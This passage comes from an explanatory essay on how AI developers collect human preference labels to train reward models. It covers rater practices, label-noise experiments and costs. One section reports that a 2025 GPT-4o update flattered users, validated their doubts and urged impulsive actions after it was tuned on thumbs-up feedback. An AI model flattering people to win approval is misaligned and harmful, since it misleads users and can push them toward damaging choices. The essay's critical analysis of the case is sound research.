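A developer therefore needs human comparisons to justify the replacement. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding when a model can replace human raters, and applies it separately to different tasks. Separate tests matter because a model that judges factual answers well may still judge tone poorly. RedNote also checks each new version of its judges against a fixed set of examples and runs it alongside the live system before adopting it, which protects against changes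 in the judge over time.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Companies can also learn from their products' users, who know what they wanted from an answer, whereas paid raters have to guess. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters might misread a user's intention. But users choose whether to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and heavy users can click many times. A company can limit each user's influence and weight the responses, as it can with paid raters, but it still has to decide what the clicks measure.

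OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a follow-up quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it added that the update had introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

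*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that before releasing the update, OpenAI told testers to focus on tone and style but did not explicitly ask them to look for sycophancy. Some testers said that the model seemed slightly "off". The company released the update anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions.

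More data would not have solved this. If users approved of a flattering answer in 60% of a million independent clicks, the company would know the approval rate with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, but it still would not know whether the answer was true or whether following it left the user better off.

Random assignment in an A/B test can establish that a new version causes users to click more, but the company still has to choose an outcome that reflects what it wants from the model. A test of how often the model endorsed users' false claims could have detected the problem with a few hundred prompts. The company could also have written a launch rule in advance for cases where testers had doubts and users did not.

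OpenAI published its fuller explanation only a week after the release. It offers a diagnosis but no experiment, so we cannot tell how sycophantic the model would have been with all the other changes and without the thumbs-up reward. Still, the company's evidence points to a poor choice of measure, and nothing in it suggests that there were too few users.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That addresses the short time frame but still relies on users' satisfaction, which experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed is an unreliable way to detect flattery.

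RedNote's measures more closely reflect what its users were trying to do. In an A/B test, Wu and colleagues found that the new assistant reduced the rate of repeated searches by 2.81%. A repeated search is a fairly direct sign that the first answer was inadequate, but a confident false answer can also persuade someone to stop looking.

### Why companies leave practices out

Companies have given some of their reasons for departing from experimental psychology standards. OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons "for cost reasons" and had raters rank several answers at once to save time. It kept the team of raters small so that researchers could communicate closely with people who worked on the task full-time. Ouyang and colleagues also say that the company could not legally hire contractors based on demographic criteria, which would make it difficult to recruit a representative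 sample directly. Anthropic said it did not use known-answer items because they did not suit open-ended conversations.

Companies' reasons for not disclosing a practice are mostly inferred. Chalkidis's survey offers four hypotheses. It treats trade secrecy as possible but gives more weight to the other three: companies now concentrate on reasoning and other new abilities, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and they rely more on AI-generated data. Anthropic's instructions for provoking harmful answers did tell raters that the project was confidential, but the company later published both the instructions and the data, so the confidentiality notice is weak evidence of a lasting policy of secrecy.

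Outsourcing could also limit what a company knows about its raters. If a vendor recruits and manages them, the company may never receive their response times or learn how many failed a check. In their work on paying raters, Liu and colleagues argue that people will drift toward random choices to save effort if nobody monitors their work. A vendor paid by the comparison would have little incentive to look for such choices unless the company asked. However, no company document described here says that outsourcing led the company to omit a standard.

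Shuffling two answers takes almost no time or money, and disclosing it would not help a competitor, so neither expense nor secrecy is a good explanation for why researchers did not report answer order. The software may have shuffled the answers and the researchers thought this too obvious to mention, or nobody may have considered it. Anthropic's published data don't show whether the answers were shuffled, because they identify the chosen and rejected answers in each pair but not which one the rater saw first.

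## Whether stricter collection produces better models

Companies have built widely used chatbots while reporting few of the precautions described so far. A developer could reasonably ask whether stricter collection would improve the trained model or only make the data easier to defend.

### The case against stricter methods

Reward models already work well enough to train useful products. They learn from thousands of comparisons, so random errors should largely cancel out. The money for extra checks could buy more comparisons instead.

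Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how much random error reward models can tolerate. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs from four public datasets and reported that performance was largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong.

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and random mistakes reverse 30% of their labels. A still wins 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so the reward model learns that A is better, but with less confidence. An accuracy test checks only which answer gets the higher score, so its result changes little.

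However, "largely unaffected" understates the loss. With 30% of labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Guessing alone gives 50% accuracy, so a model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test with Anthropic's preference data and also measured the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. For the smaller of two reward models, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but swapping about 16% halved the gap. Halving the larger model's gap required swapping about 33%.

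Wu then used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. A reward model trained on data with half the labels swapped picked no better than chance, yet its scores for those picks kept rising as it chose from more answers. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test relies on those labels being sound.

Serious errors can therefore go unnoticed when a reward model seems to work. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with AI-generated ratings. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

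### Whether to buy more data instead

Random errors also make data less informative. If a share f of labels is wrong at random, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two answers people prefer grows by this factor:

1 / (1 − 2f)²

The factor is 2.8 when 20% of labels are wrong and 1.6 when 10% are. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% therefore makes each comparison worth about 1.8 of the old ones. A method that achieves this is good value if it raises the price per comparison by less than about 78%. Taking the majority of three raters would also reduce a 20% error rate to about 10%, but at three times the price. A reward model learns from many different pairs, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many comparisons it requires.

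Buying more data of the same kind may also bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select answers. The best improvement they could achieve closely followed this formula, where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants:

improvement = a + b × √(ln M)

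Under this formula, going from 600 to 20,000 comparisons produces about 60% of the gain from going from 600 to 300,000. Tripling the data to 60,000 adds another 17% of that gain. The trend held when random errors reversed 33.6% of the labels, but the errors could still have made results worse at every dataset size.

The experiment is a poor guide to exactly how much a model gains from more human data. A large reward model supplied all the labels, and each prompt had 300 comparisons, so 20,000 comparisons covered only about 67 prompts. A project with 20,000 different prompts might gain more from adding data, or stop improving at a different point.

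Other evidence suggests that the benefit depends on what the developer wants to measure. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models on up to 15 million preferences from public forums. More data consistently helped the models detect deceptive answers, but performance on subjective preferences showed no scaling trend. Shen and colleagues found that training on 10,000 examples from one dataset could produce better results on a general test than training on 140,000 from another, so relevance can matter more than size.

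### Errors that more data does not remove

Systematic errors do not cancel out, as the earlier example of a fixed answer order showed, and they can reverse a ranking. Suppose careful raters would prefer a short answer to a longer one 60% of the time, but a bias toward length shifts the score difference by 0.5 toward the longer answer. Raters would then choose the short answer only 48% of the time.

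Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a reward model is likely to absorb such a shift, because it learns to reward whatever features the raters consistently favor. Wu's experiments support the broader point that it matters which labels are wrong. Reward models lost nearly everything they had learned when Wu swapped the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, but kept most of it when the swapped labels were the 30% with the largest gaps. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. Raters who guess on close pairs would get only about half of them wrong, so guessing should do less damage.

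*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a contrary result. It tested systematic and random label errors on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, between 80.8% and 84.6% after systematic shifts of various sizes, and 80.4% with random errors in 25% of the labels. The paper describes the shifts as calibration errors, which seem closer to using a rating scale too generously than to favoring flattery or length. Reward models may tolerate overly generous ratings and still learn to favor flattery or length from biased ones.

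### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether stricter collection produces better models, a developer would randomly assign raters to collection methods and give each method the same prompts, answers and budget. It would then train a reward model on each method's choices and compare the models on the same test. The test labels should come from an independent source, such as verified facts or users' success with an answer, because labels from one of the competing methods might give that method's reward model an unfair advantage.

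Testing two collection methods on equal budgets is different from testing them on equal numbers of labels, because stricter collection can cost more per label. If an ordinary comparison costs $5 and one with fact-checking costs $10, a $50,000 budget buys 10,000 ordinary comparisons or 5,000 checked ones. The checked labels have to be good enough to make up for the smaller number.

The test set also has to be large. If the two reward models disagree on 20% of 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 2.8 percentage points. With 4,000 pairs it falls to 1.4. The developer should also divide each method's raters into several groups and train a separate model on each group's choices. Otherwise, a few unusual raters could make one method look better.

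The available experiments each meet some of these conditions, but no published experiment with human comparisons of chatbot answers appears to meet them all. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how much unstable judgments harm reward models.

### Giving raters more information

The largest reported gain with human raters comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Raters checked preference pairs from public datasets under three sets of conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each resulting dataset. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

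| What raters could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the qualities to look for and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same raters worked under all three conditions, so differences between raters cannot explain the gains. Each condition used different pairs so that raters would not remember earlier answers, but the three sets had similar mixes of tasks, objective questions and controversial topics. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of one another. The rest of the training method stayed the same.

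That 0.6-point difference is larger than the 0.4-point gain from the simplest condition and nearly as large as the increase from 0.4 to 1.1 points. The full protocol's 3.2-point gain is much harder to attribute to the choice of pairs. But raters may have improved with practice if they reached the full protocol last, and the paper does not report randomizing the order of the conditions. It also gives only one score per condition, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

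The Skywork experiment mainly tested the benefit of giving raters more information, and it did not measure the benefit of randomizing the order of answers. A rater can use a search engine to find out which answer is true, but this does not prevent a tendency to choose the first answer. Randomizing the order deals with that tendency, and a developer could adopt either practice without the other.

The benefit probably depends on the type of question. About three-quarters of the project's pairs were objective, and several of its benchmarks reward correct answers. In a separate check, people working without AI tools agreed with 81% of the project's verified labels on objective questions, compared with 87% for a combination of human and AI judgment. On subjective questions, the figures were 76% and 77%. People using AI tools also produced the verified labels, so the comparison may favor the combination.

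Human work still seems to have mattered. In another part of the study, human filtering of the data added 2.3 points to the starting score, compared with 0.1 for filtering by AI judges alone. The researchers estimate that each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, well below the $1 to $10 assumed for the hypothetical project. They did not compare the three conditions at equal cost, and looking up facts usually takes longer than choosing without checking.

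### Changing the labeling format

The tweet-labeling experiment by Kern and colleagues was better controlled, but its task was less like preference labeling. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 917 raters to one of the five formats and collected three labels per tweet in every format for the same 3,000 tweets. They trained models on 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750, repeating the training ten times per format.

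For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other four models. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on offensive and inoffensive tweets. For hate speech, balanced accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. The single-screen model ranked second to last there but first on another measure, so separate screens were not better on every measure.

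Even the order of two questions affected the trained models. Balanced accuracy for hate speech was 70.4% when annotators judged each tweet for hate speech before offensive language, and 68.1% when they judged offensive language first. Kern and colleagues conclude that no format was clearly best and suggest using several formats in one project.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with labels from all five formats, because there was no independent record of which tweets were truly offensive. The formats also differed in workload. Most raters with a single screen per tweet saw 50 screens, while raters in the other formats saw up to 100 for the same number of tweets.

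The study's main lesson for collecting preferences is that a developer can randomize the format and measure its effect on a trained model. The effect may be a different size for preference data. A format that makes raters more likely to call a tweet offensive changes the tweet's label, but when raters compare two answers, it might affect their judgment of both equally and leave their preference unchanged. A format that draws their attention to tone instead of accuracy would still affect which answer they prefer.

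### Other experiments with trained models

The driving-game experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* come closest to the ideal design, and most of the interventions helped a program learn to play. Training participants in the regret rule helped even in the second game, where their choices had not measurably moved toward that rule. Each group had only ten people, so that improvement may reflect who was in the group. The researchers also judged these learning results by inspecting graphs instead of running a statistical test.

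In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same answers to the same prompts. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while models trained only on comparisons scored between 91.5 and 92.7. Training the ratings model further on comparisons raised its score to 93.7.

This does not show that ratings are the better format to collect. Raters always scored the answers before comparing them, and the two formats used different training formulas. The differences are also small, and according to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gains on this benchmark do not reliably carry over to other tests.

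Detailed instructions can produce worse results than simple ones, at least when an AI does the labeling. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had one model label answers under six protocols, then trained language models on the same number of pairs from each. The starting model averaged 34.0 across several benchmarks. The simplest protocol, which scored one answer at a time, raised this to 43.5, compared with 41.5 for a basic comparison of two answers and 40.3 for a comparison with detailed guidelines and explanations.

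He and colleagues suggest that presenting two answers at once overloaded the judge and that checklists narrowed its judgment. Human raters might respond differently, and in the Skywork experiment more guidance seemed to help them. Still, longer guidelines may not produce better labels.

### What each practice would cost

The hypothetical project's 20,000 comparisons cost $100,000 at $5 each. The table lists practices from cheapest to most expensive, using the earlier figure of $500 to recruit and train each new rater.

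| Practice | Extra cost | Evidence that it improves a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize and record the order of answers | Almost nothing | No direct test, but it prevents a known confound |
| Randomly assign raters to two versions of the question | Almost nothing | Moderate: the format affected models in a randomized study of tweets |
| Keep a dated protocol and change log | A few hours of staff time | No direct test |
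| Give each rater 10 known-answer items | $2,500 | Indirect: removing careless labels should reduce random error |
| Repeat 5% of comparisons | $5,000 for 1,000 comparisons | No direct test, because repeats mainly measure reliability |
| Provide search and AI tools | $100,000 if each comparison takes twice as long | Moderate: a large gain in one study that did not randomize the conditions |
| Use 320 raters instead of 50 | $135,000 | No direct test, though it makes win rates much more precise |
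| Collect three labels per pair | $200,000 for 40,000 comparisons | Mixed: it reduces random error, but new pairs may help more |

For factual questions, giving raters search and AI tools has the strongest evidence, because the gain was large and the raters were judging chatbot answers. Testing the question format has the second strongest. The evidence for known-answer items and triple labeling comes mostly from experiments in which researchers add artificial errors, and the remaining practices have not been tested directly on trained reward models.

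The lack of evidence that stricter collection improves models matters little for practices that cost almost nothing. Randomizing the order of responses is worthwhile because it makes comparisons between models fairer, even if it never improves a benchmark score. A practice that doubles or triples the cost of collection needs stronger support, ideally from a pilot that trains reward models on data collected with and without it.

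Spending the $5,000 on repeated comparisons could also save money. If raters rarely reverse their choices, triple labeling has little momentary error to average out, and the developer can spend the $200,000 on something else.
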